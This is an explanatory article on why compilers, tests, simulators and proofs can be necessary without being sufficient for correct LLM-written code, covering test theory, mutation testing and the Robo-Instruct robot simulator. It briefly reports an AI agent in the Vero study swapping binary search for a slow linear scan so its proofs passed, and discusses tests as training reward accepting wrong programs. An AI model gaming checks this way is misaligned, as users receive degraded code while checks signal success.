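# Necessary and sufficient correctness checks for programs written by language models

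## What does it mean for a check to be necessary or sufficient for a correct program?

A check is any automatic procedure that takes a program and returns pass or fail, such as a compiler, test suite, simulator or proof tool. People want a failure to be grounds for rejecting the program and a pass to be grounds for trusting it. These properties are separate, and a check can fully justify rejecting the programs that fail it while giving almost no reason to trust the ones that pass.

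The difference matters more now that large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, write so much code from descriptions in ordinary English. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this "vibe coding" and note that Google had already reported making over 30% of its software this way. Models write programs faster than anyone can read them, and some users could not read them anyway. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* that AI agents increasingly write code to carry out actions for users with little or no programming expertise.

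Automatic checks can do the work that a human reader used to do. One approach is to generate programs until one passes the checks, then use that program. Developers also use test suites to compute the reward when they train models to program. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a training set-up in which the model proposes a fix, the tests run, and the score depends on the result. If a check accepts some kind of wrong program, repeated generation has a fair chance of producing one that passes, and nobody may look at it before it runs.

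### Correct according to what?

Informally, correct software does what it is supposed to do. *Design by Contract and Assertions*, an introduction to writing specifications in the programming language Eiffel, points out that someone has to express what a program is supposed to do, which is hard, before anyone can tell whether it is correct.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a customer who wants a phone app that filters out annoying calls from call centres. The intent is what the customer wants, and the specification is a statement of what the program must do on every permitted input. In this example, the specification requires the app to keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days, look up each incoming number, and block the call if the number is on the list. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher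 Raymond Turner, who describes a specification as having "correctness jurisdiction" over the thing built. If a new call centre rings from a number not yet on the list, the app lets the call through. The app is correct by its specification, but the customer is still annoyed because the specification captured only part of the intent.

Correctness is a relation between a program and a specification, so the same program can be correct under one specification and incorrect under another. For example, a function that returns the distinct elements of a list in ascending order is correct if it was meant to sort the list and remove duplicates, but incorrect if it was only meant to sort the list, because it drops repeated elements.

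A precondition is a condition that must hold before a function may run, so it determines which inputs are permitted. For example, a square-root function for real numbers needs an argument that is not negative. A postcondition is a condition that the result must meet. For the square root, the result times itself must equal the argument, within rounding error. A function that returns nonsense for the square root of −4 has not violated this specification, because the caller broke the precondition.

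### Two one-way guarantees

Fix a specification. A check is necessary if every correct program passes it:

correct ⇒ pass, or equivalently, fail ⇒ wrong.

A check is sufficient if only correct programs pass it:

pass ⇒ correct, or equivalently, wrong ⇒ fail.

If K is the set of correct programs and P is the set of programs that pass a check, the check is necessary when K is a subset of P, sufficient when P is a subset of K, and both when P equals K. Either property alone is easy to achieve with a useless check. A check that passes every program is necessary, because no correct program fails it, and a check that fails every program is sufficient, because no incorrect program passes it.

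Any program and any check give one of four outcomes:

| | The program is correct | The program is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It passes | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| It fails | False rejection | Correct rejection |

A necessary check never rejects a correct program, and a sufficient check never accepts an incorrect one. Several necessary checks run together form another necessary check, usually a better one. Each added check shrinks P, the set of programs that pass, while K, the set of correct programs, stays inside it. But adding checks is not guaranteed to shrink P all the way down to K.

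Councilman and colleagues use the same picture for the gap between specification and intent. They define one set as the programs that would satisfy the user and another as the programs that meet the written specification. They expect the second set to contain the first, and to be larger, when the user has described the task well. For example, a request to create a file at a given path leaves open the file's contents, owner and permissions, so many programs meet it that the user would reject. Meeting a good specification is therefore necessary for meeting the intent, but not sufficient. No tool can close the remaining gap by computation, because the user's set exists only in the user's head.

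The technical literature often calls these two properties "sound" and "complete", but different communities use the words in opposite senses. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as the procedure that decides whether the behaviour in a test run is right. It calls an oracle sound if it accepts only right behaviour, and complete if it accepts all right behaviour, so sound corresponds to sufficient. People who build bug-finding tools call a tool sound if every failure it reports is real, which corresponds to necessary. Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, traces the confusion to the claims that tools make. "Sound" always means that the claim implies the truth, but a verifier's claim is that the program has no errors, and a bug finder's claim is that a particular error exists. Smaragdakis therefore remarks that a sound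 verifier is a complete bug finder.

### A sorting function

*Djinnlang* (2026), which presents a programming language with a language model inside its compiler, calls sorting the canonical example for any specification language. Sorting is familiar, but the obvious way to specify it is incomplete.

An obvious check for a function that should sort a list of whole numbers is that its output is in ascending order, meaning that no number is smaller than the one before it. Every correct sorting function passes this check, so it is necessary. But a function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list also passes on every input, because an empty list contains no number smaller than the one before it. The check is therefore not sufficient.

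A second condition closes the hole: the output has the same elements as the input, equally often. "Equally often" has to be there, or else the function that drops repeats would pass, turning [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The second condition would not do alone either. A function that returns its input untouched satisfies it on every list, and has sorted nothing. Together the two conditions are what people mean by sorting, and *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) writes them as a one-line definition for Rocq, a tool for machine-checked proofs. In ordinary notation, f is a sorting function if

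for every list *l*: f(*l*) is a permutation of *l*, and f(*l*) is sorted.

A permutation is a rearrangement, so it keeps every element and the number of times each occurs.

Specifications in serious use have the same defect that the empty-list trick exploits. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of reference specifications for verified code, lists 80 findings of faults, including specifications satisfied by an empty list, an empty string, or a program that always answers −1. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the specifications they had translated from one formal language to another and also found a handful with trivial solutions. Some of these flaws were introduced in translation, while others were already in the human-written originals.

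The definition of sorting requires two conditions to hold for every list, but testers usually check only some lists. Suppose a tester runs the function that drops repeats on [2, 1], [5, 3, 9] and the empty list. Both conditions hold each time because none of these lists contains a repeat. Meeting the conditions on every input is sufficient for the function to be correct. Meeting them on the inputs tried is only necessary, however many lists the tester tries.

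*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example. ChatGPT wrote a function to return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. The function sorted the elements correctly, but its last line converted the result to a set, a data structure that does not preserve order. The function still passed its tests in HumanEval, a well-known collection of programming tasks for language models that averaged fewer than ten tests per task.

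### What decides whether an output is right

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program, the output, and the oracle. Its running example is a function that tells whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns no. To judge that output, the oracle needs a source for the rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

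With sorting, the two conditions can serve as the oracle, so nobody has to work out the sorted list in advance. For most real programs, the right answers take a lot of work to find, so testers use something weaker. One option is to treat the program's current behaviour as the standard, which catches later changes but misses any bug that is already there. Recently, testers have also used language models to write the oracle or judge the output directly. In just over half of the studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the verdict rested on no specification, which leaves little to support it if somebody challenges it.

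Because an oracle evaluates only one run and a check evaluates the whole program, a test suite can be far from sufficient even if its oracle is never wrong about a run. The three lists above are an example.

### The usual checks, from weak to strong

Programmers use a fairly standard series of checks, from quick and weak to slow and strong. For each check, there is an incorrect sorting function that passes it.

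| Check | What a pass rules out | A wrong sorting function that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parses | Text that breaks the grammar of the language, such as an unclosed bracket | One that uses a variable nobody defined |
| Compiles | Names and references that the compiler cannot resolve | One that returns a single number, if the compiler ignores types |
| Type-checks | Values of the wrong kind, such as a number where a list belongs | One that returns its input untouched |
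| Runs without error | Crashes on the inputs tried | One that returns the list backwards |
| Passes tests | Wrong outputs on the inputs tried | One that drops repeats, if no test list has any |
| Meets stated properties | Outputs that break a stated condition on the inputs tried, often a great many machine-made ones | One that fails only on lists longer than any tried |
| Is proved | Any departure from the written specification, on any permitted input | One that always returns the empty list, if the specification mentions only ascending order |

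Type-checking shows less about correctness than it seems to. Course notes from Northeastern University give the example of a customer who asks for a function that takes a list of integers and returns a list of integers. A function that returns its argument unchanged meets that request exactly. Checking that a program runs without error needs no specification, because a crash is nearly always a fault whatever the program is for. Barr and colleagues call this an implicit oracle. It doesn't test whether the output is meaningful.

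Parsing, compiling, type-checking and proof all examine the text of a program without running it, while testing runs the program. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (Huang, Meyer and Oriol, 2026) treats this as the basic contrast between tests and proofs. Because a proof doesn't depend on running the program, it can cover inputs that nobody has tried.

The table's order is only approximate. A single test that [2, 1] should come back as [1, 2] catches the function that always returns an empty list, but the property "the output is in ascending order" would not catch it even if checked on a million lists. A check's strength depends at least as much on what its author chose to check as on its row in the table.

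Even a proof shows only that a program meets its written specification. *Vero* (2026) studied whether AI agents can build formally verified software, and one of its tasks concerned sortedcontainers, a library that keeps collections in order. The original library finds positions in a list by binary search, halving the range at each step. The agent replaced this with a scan through the elements one by one, which is much slower on long lists but much easier to prove things about. The new version satisfied every scored specification because the specifications covered inputs and outputs but not running time.

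### Tests that are neither

The checks in the sorting example all accepted some incorrect functions, but none rejected a correct one. Tests for real software often reject correct programs too.

In an example from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a user reports that exporting to an unknown format produces an obscure internal error and asks for a clear message instead. The test requires the exact wording "Unsupported format: 'xls'". A program that prints "Cannot export to xls" does what the user asked but fails the test, so passing the test is not necessary for correctness. Passing is not sufficient by itself either, because a program that printed the required message for every format, including those it should support, would pass. K and P therefore overlap, but neither contains the other.

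Benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which gives models real bug reports from open-source projects, take their tests from the change that originally fixed the bug. The people who wrote those tests wanted to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to allow for others.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) collects real cases of tests that reject seemingly valid fixes and tests that accept faulty ones. In one case, a program crashed on an out-of-range year. A candidate fix caught the error and returned the fallback text that the program already used for other malformed input, which seems sensible, but the tests required the literal text "0-0-0", which the bug report never mentioned. In another, from the Python code checker pylint, the tests import a helper function by name although the bug report doesn't specify it, so a fix that works without that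 function fails. In Django, a framework for building websites, the tests accepted a patch that broke a requirement about the order of query results.

When tests supply the reward in training, a false rejection also trains the model away from a correct solution. *Arctic-SWE* describes a bug report that a program's help text left out one of its options. One patch added the option to the printed text, as the report asked, but received a reward of zero. The test required the function that produces the help text to return a string, and the patched function printed it instead. The example was hand-picked, and the evidence that the patch worked is a judge's written assessment.

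Deciding whether a test is too narrow takes judgement, because bug reports omit many details. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* allows a test to require what a careful reader would infer from the report, such as a standard type of error or behaviour that matches an existing pattern in the code. A test is too narrow if it accepts only one of several reasonable choices. Careful readers will sometimes disagree about whether a test is too narrow. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the usual assumption of a single true oracle for a software system unreasonable, because engineers may differ about the right behaviour.

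## Why can a finite set of tests not certify a program?

Suppose every expected output in a test suite is right and no correct program fails the suite. Passing it still does not prove a program correct if the suite omits even one permitted input.

Let f be the function that the specification requires, T the finite set of inputs tested, and u a permitted input outside T. Define a program g by

g(x) = f(x) for every x other than u, and g(u) = some wrong answer.

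The program g gives the right output on every test in T but is still wrong, and this can happen however large T is. A function that sorts every list except [8, 3, 5], which it returns unchanged, will pass a suite of a million lists that doesn't include [8, 3, 5]. Adding that list to the suite catches this function, but not one that fails only on another untested list, such as [8, 3, 6]. Every wrong program fails on some input, but a suite that omits even one input can't detect a program that fails only there.

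Few people would write g on purpose, but ordinary faults can behave the same way. A date function that mishandles only 29 February is right on 1,460 of every 1,461 days.

Testing every possible input would take too long even for a function of one 64-bit number. Such a function has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A function of two such numbers would take about 10²² years at the same rate.

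Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, made the same calculation for a computer at his university, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years at tens of microseconds each. At a billion a second, it would take about seven months. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

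Dijkstra remarked that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He derived this from an argument about black boxes, which a tester can judge only by supplying inputs and observing outputs. He concluded that anyone who wants to establish correctness has to look inside the box. He also pointed out how reliable the parts of a large program need to be. If each of N components is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole program is correct with probability pᴺ, so a hundred components at 99% each give about 37%.

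### Choosing the tests well

A tester who reads the program can choose inputs that suit it. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, worked out what a rule for choosing tests would have to achieve for a pass to count as proof. Such a rule is called a test criterion, and it determines which sets of tests are thorough enough. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey of the field, describe the two properties that a criterion needs:

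- It is reliable for a program if all the test sets that meet it give the same verdict.
- It is valid for a program if, whenever the program is wrong, at least one test set that meets it fails.

If a test criterion is both valid and reliable, a single passing test set that meets it proves the program correct. Suppose the program were wrong. Some test set that meets the criterion would fail, because the criterion is valid, and all the others would then fail too, because it is reliable. This contradicts the fact that one passed.

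For a sorting function, the criterion "test only the list [1]" is reliable, because only one test set meets it. It is not valid if the function fails only on longer lists. The criterion "test any one list" is valid for every incorrect function, but usually not reliable, because some lists reveal the fault and others miss it.

The theorem is only useful to someone who can show that a criterion has both properties for the program at hand. Zhu and colleagues report a later result by Weyuker and Ostrand that every criterion has at least one of the two properties for any given program. If a criterion is not valid, the program passes every test set that meets it. The results therefore all agree, which makes the criterion reliable. Which property is missing depends on the program's errors, which the tester does not know.

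William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion has both properties for all programs. A small family of programs shows why. For any program M, we can write a second program that takes a whole number n, runs M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. The second program always finishes, and if its specification is "always return 0", it is correct exactly when M never stops.

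If a procedure could read any such program and produce a finite test set that the program passes only if it is correct, running those tests would settle whether M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle this for every M, so no such test-writing procedure exists. Each program does have a suitable test set, but no general method can find it. If M stops after 900 steps, the single input 900 exposes the fault, and if M never stops, any test set will do.

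Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem therefore applies to any specification of what a program should compute that some programs meet and others do not. It still allows methods that work on many programs.

### Coverage

According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers turned after Howden's result from ideal criteria to ones that testers could apply. The best-known criteria measure coverage, which is how much of the program the tests run. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement, branch coverage requires them to take every branch at every decision, and path coverage requires them to follow every path from start to finish.

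Suppose a shop ships orders of 50 or more free and charges 5 for the rest:

```python
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

A tester tries an order of 80, expecting a shipping charge of 0, and an order of 20, expecting a charge of 5. Both tests pass, and together they run every line, take both branches and follow both paths. But an order of exactly 50 should ship free, and this function charges 5 for it.

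Coverage records which code ran, but not whether the tests used values that would reveal a bug. It also doesn't detect code that the author never wrote. If the shop also charges extra for overseas orders and the function has no line for that, two tests still cover 100% of the function. *Toward a theory of test data selection* showed by example that testing every statement or path is usually not enough. *Program Testing Complexity and Test Criteria* (1980) found that statement, branch and path coverage all fall well short of guaranteeing correctness, even for very restricted classes of programs.

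Full coverage may also be impossible. Romanik and Vitter's *Using Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension to Analyze the Testing Complexity of Program Segments* cites a proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, which branches can ever run. So a tester who cannot get past 95% coverage cannot always tell whether the tests are incomplete or the remaining 5% can never run.

### Knowing the right answer

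All of this assumes that the tester knows what each output should be. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the right output is too difficult in practice. Many programs fit this definition, since people often write a program to find an answer they don't know. Tools can generate many test inputs, but Barr and colleagues note that this doesn't determine what the program should do with them. They define the "ground truth" as an oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases.

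An oracle can also be wrong. Suppose the shop's tester believes that free shipping starts above 50, and writes a test that shipping for an order of 50 should cost 5. The faulty function passes and a correct one fails. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, describes an oracle as a useful aid that sometimes leads to the wrong decision. When a language model writes both the function and its tests, a single misreading of the request may make both wrong in the same way, so that the faulty function passes.

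Testers who don't know the correct outputs can sometimes check a relation between outputs instead, a method called metamorphic testing. For example, the sine of x should equal the sine of π − x, so a tester can check a sine function without knowing either value. But a function that always returns zero also passes this check, so the check is necessary but not sufficient.

### When finite tests are enough

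Dijkstra's remark has exceptions. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and at a billion tests a second, testing them all takes a little over four seconds. Doing so proves the function correct if the oracle is right and the output depends only on the input. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds that tests can establish a limited claim about a function with unlimited inputs, such as that it works for any date within 10,000 years of today. That range contains only about 7.3 million dates, so all of them can be tested.

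A finite set of tests can also suffice over an infinite domain if the tester knows that the program belongs to a restricted family. Suppose the specification is a polynomial of degree at most d, and the tester knows the program computes one too. Then d + 1 different inputs are enough, so a straight line needs two and a quadratic needs three. If the two polynomials agree on all of these inputs, their difference is a polynomial of degree at most d with at least d + 1 zeros. Only the zero polynomial has that many, so the two are the same.

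The number of test points grows quickly with the number of variables. Lipton (2009), in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, explains that a fixed procedure may need as many as (d + 1)ⁿ points for a polynomial of degree d in n variables, which is about 7 × 10²⁰ for degree 10 and 20 variables. Random points can make a missed error very unlikely with far fewer tests. If the tester picks each variable's value at random from a set S, a polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere evaluates to zero with probability at most d/|S|. With 1,000 values to pick from, a wrong polynomial of degree 10 therefore passes one random test at most 1% of the time, and ten independent tests with probability at most 10⁻²⁰. Lipton and Richard DeMillo published a version of this result in 1978 with program testing in mind.

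For some families of programs, a single test is enough to certify correctness. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues proved this in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980) for simple LISP programs that only take nested lists apart and reassemble them, without doing unnecessary work. If every item in the input is different, the output shows where each item went.

One if-statement can destroy the guarantee. Romanik and Vitter consider programs that compare two quantities, each either the input or a constant, and then do one of two simple pieces of arithmetic. Take a program in this family that always returns x + 2, because the condition in its if-statement is always true. Given any finite test set whose largest input is m, the following program passes:

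if x ≤ m, return x + 2; otherwise return x − 2.

It is as short and as plain as the original, and it is wrong on every input above m.

Romanik and Vitter show that a finite family of k programs never needs more than k − 1 tests, one to separate the right program from each of the others. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that the expected number is at most the logarithm of the family's size. The programs below any given length form a finite family, so in principle a finite suite can separate a correct program of a thousand characters from every wrong one of that length. But building this suite requires knowing which of those programs differ from the right one and on what inputs, which brings back the undecidable question. In all these cases the tester has to know the family before testing begins, and the tests cannot reveal it.

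### Programs that are almost right

Mutation testing makes a looser assumption about the family, which is that programmers write nearly correct programs. A tester makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as > turned into >= or 50 into 51. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original's. If mutants survive, the tests may be too weak.

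In the shipping function, changing > to >= gives a mutant that behaves like the original on orders of 80 and 20, so it survives both tests. Only an order of exactly 50 kills it. To add that test, the tester has to decide what an order of 50 should cost, and a tester who knows the rule will then find the fault.

Two hypotheses connect killing mutants with correctness. Budd and colleagues state the competent-programmer hypothesis, that the program is either correct or close to a correct one. Suppose this is true and the program passes a set of tests that distinguishes it from every nearby program that behaves differently. By the hypothesis, either the program is correct or a nearby one is. A correct nearby program would also pass the tests, so the tests would not distinguish the two. They must therefore behave identically, so the program under test is correct in this case too.

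The neighbourhood includes programs with several changes at once, which are far too numerous to try. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) proposed that a coupling effect holds in many cases, meaning that tests that uncover simple errors are also effective at uncovering much more complex ones. If so, tests that kill the mutants with one small change will also kill most of the mutants with several.

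Budd and colleagues proved that coupling always holds for decision tables in which different rules prescribe different actions. Each rule in a decision table assigns a yes, a no or a "don't care" to every condition and then prescribes some actions. A mutant of the table replaces one "don't care" with a yes or a no. A table with 20 conditions and 10 rules has at most 400 mutants, and one test is enough to kill each. Tests that kill all the mutants and use every rule also eliminate every other table with the same conditions and actions. Trying every combination of conditions would take over a million tests. Coupling can fail if different rules are allowed to prescribe the same actions. In that case, Budd and colleagues found two tables that behave differently but agree on eight tests that kill all the mutants of one of them.

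The hypotheses remain assumptions for programs in general. Budd and colleagues also proved that any automatic method of producing tests that distinguish a program from all its neighbours would decide whether the program is equivalent to each neighbour. No procedure can decide that for most interesting languages. *A Mathematical Framework for the Investigation of Testing* (1983) concluded that the competent-programmer hypothesis alone does not justify the high reliability claimed for mutation testing.

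### Do language models make human mistakes?

Both hypotheses were about human programmers. Budd and colleagues assume the programmer is competent and understands the task well. Whether a language model fits that description depends on the kinds of mistakes it makes.

Some errors in model-written code resemble human ones. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes a study in which the errors of Codex, an early code-writing model, overlapped with those in a catalogue of human programming errors. The researchers attributed this to training on large amounts of human code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) gave seven models bug-prone code to complete. The models produced about as many faulty completions as correct ones, and 44.44% of the bugs were identical to past bugs. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) cites a finding that models also reproduce simple bugs confined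 to a single statement, the kind of error that mutants imitate.

Councilman and colleagues found nearly correct programs of this sort in code for configuring computers. The task was to set a variable by replacing its line in a file. The search pattern should have ended with an equals sign, but some programs omitted it, so a search for "key" also matched "keys" and could overwrite a different variable. A test would reveal the error only if the file contained another variable with a similar name.

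Other mistakes fit the hypotheses less well. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* lists misread tasks, missing corner cases and hallucinated objects (references to things that do not exist). *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) mentions a study that identified ten bug patterns different from those in human code. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira and Vieira, 2026) analysed 86,726 model-written samples that failed to compile or crashed, and observed that generated code often leaves out basic input checks.

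Some of these mistakes are more worrying than others. A hallucinated object usually causes a crash on the first test that reaches it. A missing check, which people also forget, is harder to detect because mutants made by small changes to existing lines will not contain the absent lines. A misread task violates the competent-programmer hypothesis, because the program may be a good solution to a different problem. Almost any independent test will reveal the misreading if the two problems differ widely. Misreadings are more dangerous when they agree with the right reading on nearly every input, as "more than 50" agrees with "50 or more".

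This evidence is indirect because counting kinds of bugs does not measure whether tests that kill simple mutants also catch the complex faults in model-written code. Much of the evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, such as Codex and GPT-4, and newer models may produce different kinds of bugs.

Another reason to doubt that the competent-programmer hypothesis applies here is that it assumes the author was trying to meet the specification. When developers generate programs until one passes, or train a model with the tests as its reward, they select only for correct answers on T, the inputs tested. A careful person would be unlikely to write the program g from the start of this section, but g would pass that selection.

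## Why would a simulator accept a robot program that picks up a building?

A program that controls a robot needs an environment with rooms to enter, things to pick up and people to talk to, while the shipping function in the last section needs only a number as input. Developers often test robot programs in a simulator, because real robots are slow and can break things. The simulator contains a world model, which describes the objects, places and physical limits in the simulated robot's environment. If the world model is wrong about what the robot can lift, a program that a real robot could not carry out can finish without an error.

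*ROBO-INSTRUCT* (Hu, Guha and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator whose published rules can allow a program that tells a robot to pick up a building to pass every check. The simulator has this weakness because it was sensibly designed to handle objects and places that nobody had listed in advance.

Hu and colleagues wanted data to train small language models to write robot programs. Large proprietary models write fairly good ones, but a robot that relies on such a model needs a network connection, waits longer for its code and sends its users' requests to another company. A small model can run on the robot itself, but it writes worse programs without further training, and writing thousands of training examples by hand for each kind of robot would take too long. So they had Llama 3, an openly available model, write both the tasks and the programs using Self-Instruct, a method that shows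 a model a few worked examples and asks for more.

The programs are ordinary Python with eight extra functions for a mobile service robot. Six let the robot go to a location, pick up an object, put it down, check whether something is in the room, ask a person a question and say something aloud. The other two return its current location and a list of all the rooms. The prompt listed these functions and gave six worked examples, but it gave no information about the robot's size or strength.

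### Why not list the world in advance?

An ordinary simulator starts with a fixed list of rooms and objects. Suppose the list contains a kitchen, two offices, an apple and a mug, and Llama 3 writes a program that goes to the kitchen and picks up a watering can if there is one. A simulator that stops at any unknown name will reject this program even though it is correct. A simulator that reports every unknown object as absent will accept it, but will never run the line that picks up the can, so it will miss any mistake from that line on.

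A longer list would help, but it would have to be very long. In 5,000 pairs of tasks and programs from plain Self-Instruct, Hu and colleagues counted 1,060 different objects and 956 different locations. The simulator also has to try different arrangements, because a program that works when the apple is in the kitchen may fail when it isn't. Ten objects can be arranged in five rooms in 5¹⁰ ways, nearly ten million, if each object is in exactly one room.

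### Inventing the world as the program runs

Robo-Instruct starts each run with nothing in the world except the robot's initial position. It adds an object, person or place when the program first mentions it. The researchers call these things entities. At each call to a robot function, the simulator goes through the following steps:

1. It reads the entity's name from the call, such as "apple" in `pick("apple")`.
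2. If the name is new, it creates an entity of whatever type the call needs. `pick` needs an object, so the apple becomes an object. `go_to` needs a location, so in `go_to("kitchen")` the kitchen becomes a location.
3. It also sets the new entity's state. A call to `is_in_room("apple")` puts the apple in the room or leaves it out at random, while `go_to("kitchen")` always moves the robot to the kitchen.
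4. If the name is not new, it compares the entity's type with the type that the call needs, and stops with an error if they differ. It then checks the call's preconditions, such as that the apple is in the room, and stops with an error if one doesn't hold.
5. It updates the world and returns an answer that agrees with it.

The simulator repeats the whole run 100 times with fresh random states. A program passes only if all 100 runs finish without an error. If any run fails, Llama 3 writes a new program for the same task, up to three more times.

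Hu and colleagues took the idea from angelic execution, which they trace to a 1981 paper by the computer scientists Manfred Broy and Martin Wirsing. When a program reaches a choice that its description leaves open, angelic execution assumes whichever choice lets the program continue, as if a helpful angel had made it. Robo-Instruct makes this kind of assumption about what type of thing a name refers to, but it decides at random whether the thing is in the room, so the result may not be the one the program needs to continue.

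Each fact in the simulated world is true, false or undefined. After the robot picks up an apple, the simulator marks the presence of apples in that room as undefined, because it doesn't count how many there were. In one of the six worked examples, the robot has to take a bed sheet from the laundry room to each bedroom, and its program returns to the laundry room for another one each time. If the simulator recorded that there were no bed sheets left after the first trip, it would reject a correct program.

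The simulator catches real mistakes. One program had the robot try to pick up a watering can after finding that there was none in the room. Another had it ask Jack a question after establishing that he was absent. A third contained a mistake that a person reading the program could easily miss. It had the robot carry toys from several rooms to the living room, but put a toy down only if the living room didn't already have one. The robot left the first toy there, kept hold of the second, and failed in the third room because it can carry only one item at a time.

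### Two programs about a building

Here is a short program that asks for the impossible:

```python
if is_in_room("building"):
    pick("building")
```

The name "building" is new to the simulator when it reaches the first line. The function `is_in_room` takes an object, so the simulator treats the building as an object and chooses at random whether it is in the room. If both outcomes are equally likely, the building is absent in about half of the runs, and the program ends without doing anything. In the other runs, the building has the right type, it is in the room, and the robot's hand is empty. These conditions meet every precondition for picking it up, so the robot does so, and all 100 runs pass.

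A program consisting only of `pick("building")`, without the if-statement, also passes, because the simulator in the published pseudocode checks types and preconditions only for entities that already exist.

Now suppose the robot walks over to the building first:

```python
go_to("building")
pick("building")
```

The building is now a location, because `go_to` takes a location. On the next line, `pick` needs an object, so the simulator stops with a type error in every run. Hu and colleagues report a real program that failed this way. It sent the robot to the "item storage room" and then tried to pick up the room.

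Both programs tell the robot to pick up a building, which is impossible, but the simulator rejects only the one that also uses the building as a place. The simulator has no information about buildings beyond what the program implies, so it can detect only contradictions within the program. A program that sends the robot to the "library" to pick up the "library building" passes because the two names create two separate entities.

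Let τₚ be the types that a program p gives to the names in it, and let τ be the actual types of the things they name. The simulator runs p under τₚ, but whether p works depends on τ. In the first program, the building is an object that a robot can lift under τₚ but not under τ.

The simulator can also miss a contradiction that is plain in the text of a program, because it builds a new world for each run:

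```python
if is_in_room("person"):
    go_to("closet")
else:
    pick("closet")
```

In each run, the program uses the closet as either a location or an object, depending on whether somebody is in the room. No run uses it as both, so no run produces an error.

Language models probably rarely write programs that lift buildings, but a demonstration by Hu and colleagues includes a more likely case. A user asks the robot to check an office for a table, a chair and a monitor, and to borrow whatever is missing from a colleague, Jason, and bring it back. The small model trained on Robo-Instruct's data wrote a program that includes `pick("table")`. Hu and colleagues marked the program as a success, and it does translate the request correctly. However, few mobile service robots could carry an office table, and the simulator has no rule that would detect the problem.

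The published rules can also reject a correct program. In another of the six worked examples, the robot asks someone in the kitchen to open the fridge, then picks up a diet coke. Suppose a more careful program first checks whether a diet coke is already in the room, and asks for help only if it isn't. The simulator records that the coke is absent. Asking a person to open the fridge changes nothing in the simulated world, so the simulator reports an error when the robot tries to pick up the coke, even though the program would work in a real kitchen. Passing the check is therefore necessary for correctness only if nobody but the robot changes anything.

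### What 100 runs can miss

Random states create a second gap. If a fault shows up in a single run with probability q, and the runs are independent, the program passes all n runs with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a fault depends on one fair coin flip, q is ½, and the program has about an 8 × 10⁻³¹ chance of passing 100 runs. If the fault shows up in 1% of runs, the program's chance of passing all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

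Faults that appear only when several things happen together are much harder to find. Suppose a robot looks for a fire extinguisher in each of ten rooms and reports to the caretaker only if none of them has one. If the reporting code contains a mistake, a run reaches it only when all ten rooms lack an extinguisher. The simulator decides each room by a coin flip, so this happens with probability 1/1,024, and the program passes 100 runs about 91% of the time. Catching the mistake with 95% probability would take almost 3,100 runs.

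Repeated simulation can catch many faults. In the office-furniture demonstration, GPT-4 wrote a program that carried the first missing item to the user's office and then forgot to go back to Jason's office for the next one. A run reaches this error only if at least two of the three items are missing, Jason is in, and Jason says yes twice. If a fair coin decides each outcome, that happens in at least one run in 16, so the program would pass 100 runs at most 0.16% of the time. The simulator would almost certainly reject the program for going to the wrong room, but it would accept the request to carry a table however many runs it did. The chance q that a run exposes an impossible request of that kind is zero, so the chance of passing n runs, (1 − q)ⁿ, is 1 for every n.

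Asking the model for another program after each failure widens the sampling gap. Suppose every program that Llama 3 writes for some task has a fault that appears in 1% of runs. Each program passes with probability 37%, but Llama 3 has up to four attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that one of them passes is 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 84%, and that program goes into the training data.

### What the filter did for the trained models

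Without retries, about 51% of the programs from Self-Instruct contained errors that the simulator detected. Some were impossible robot actions, and others were ordinary programming mistakes such as undefined variables. Retries helped, but later ones helped less. Even when Llama 3 could retry ten times, about 15% of the tasks still had no valid program.

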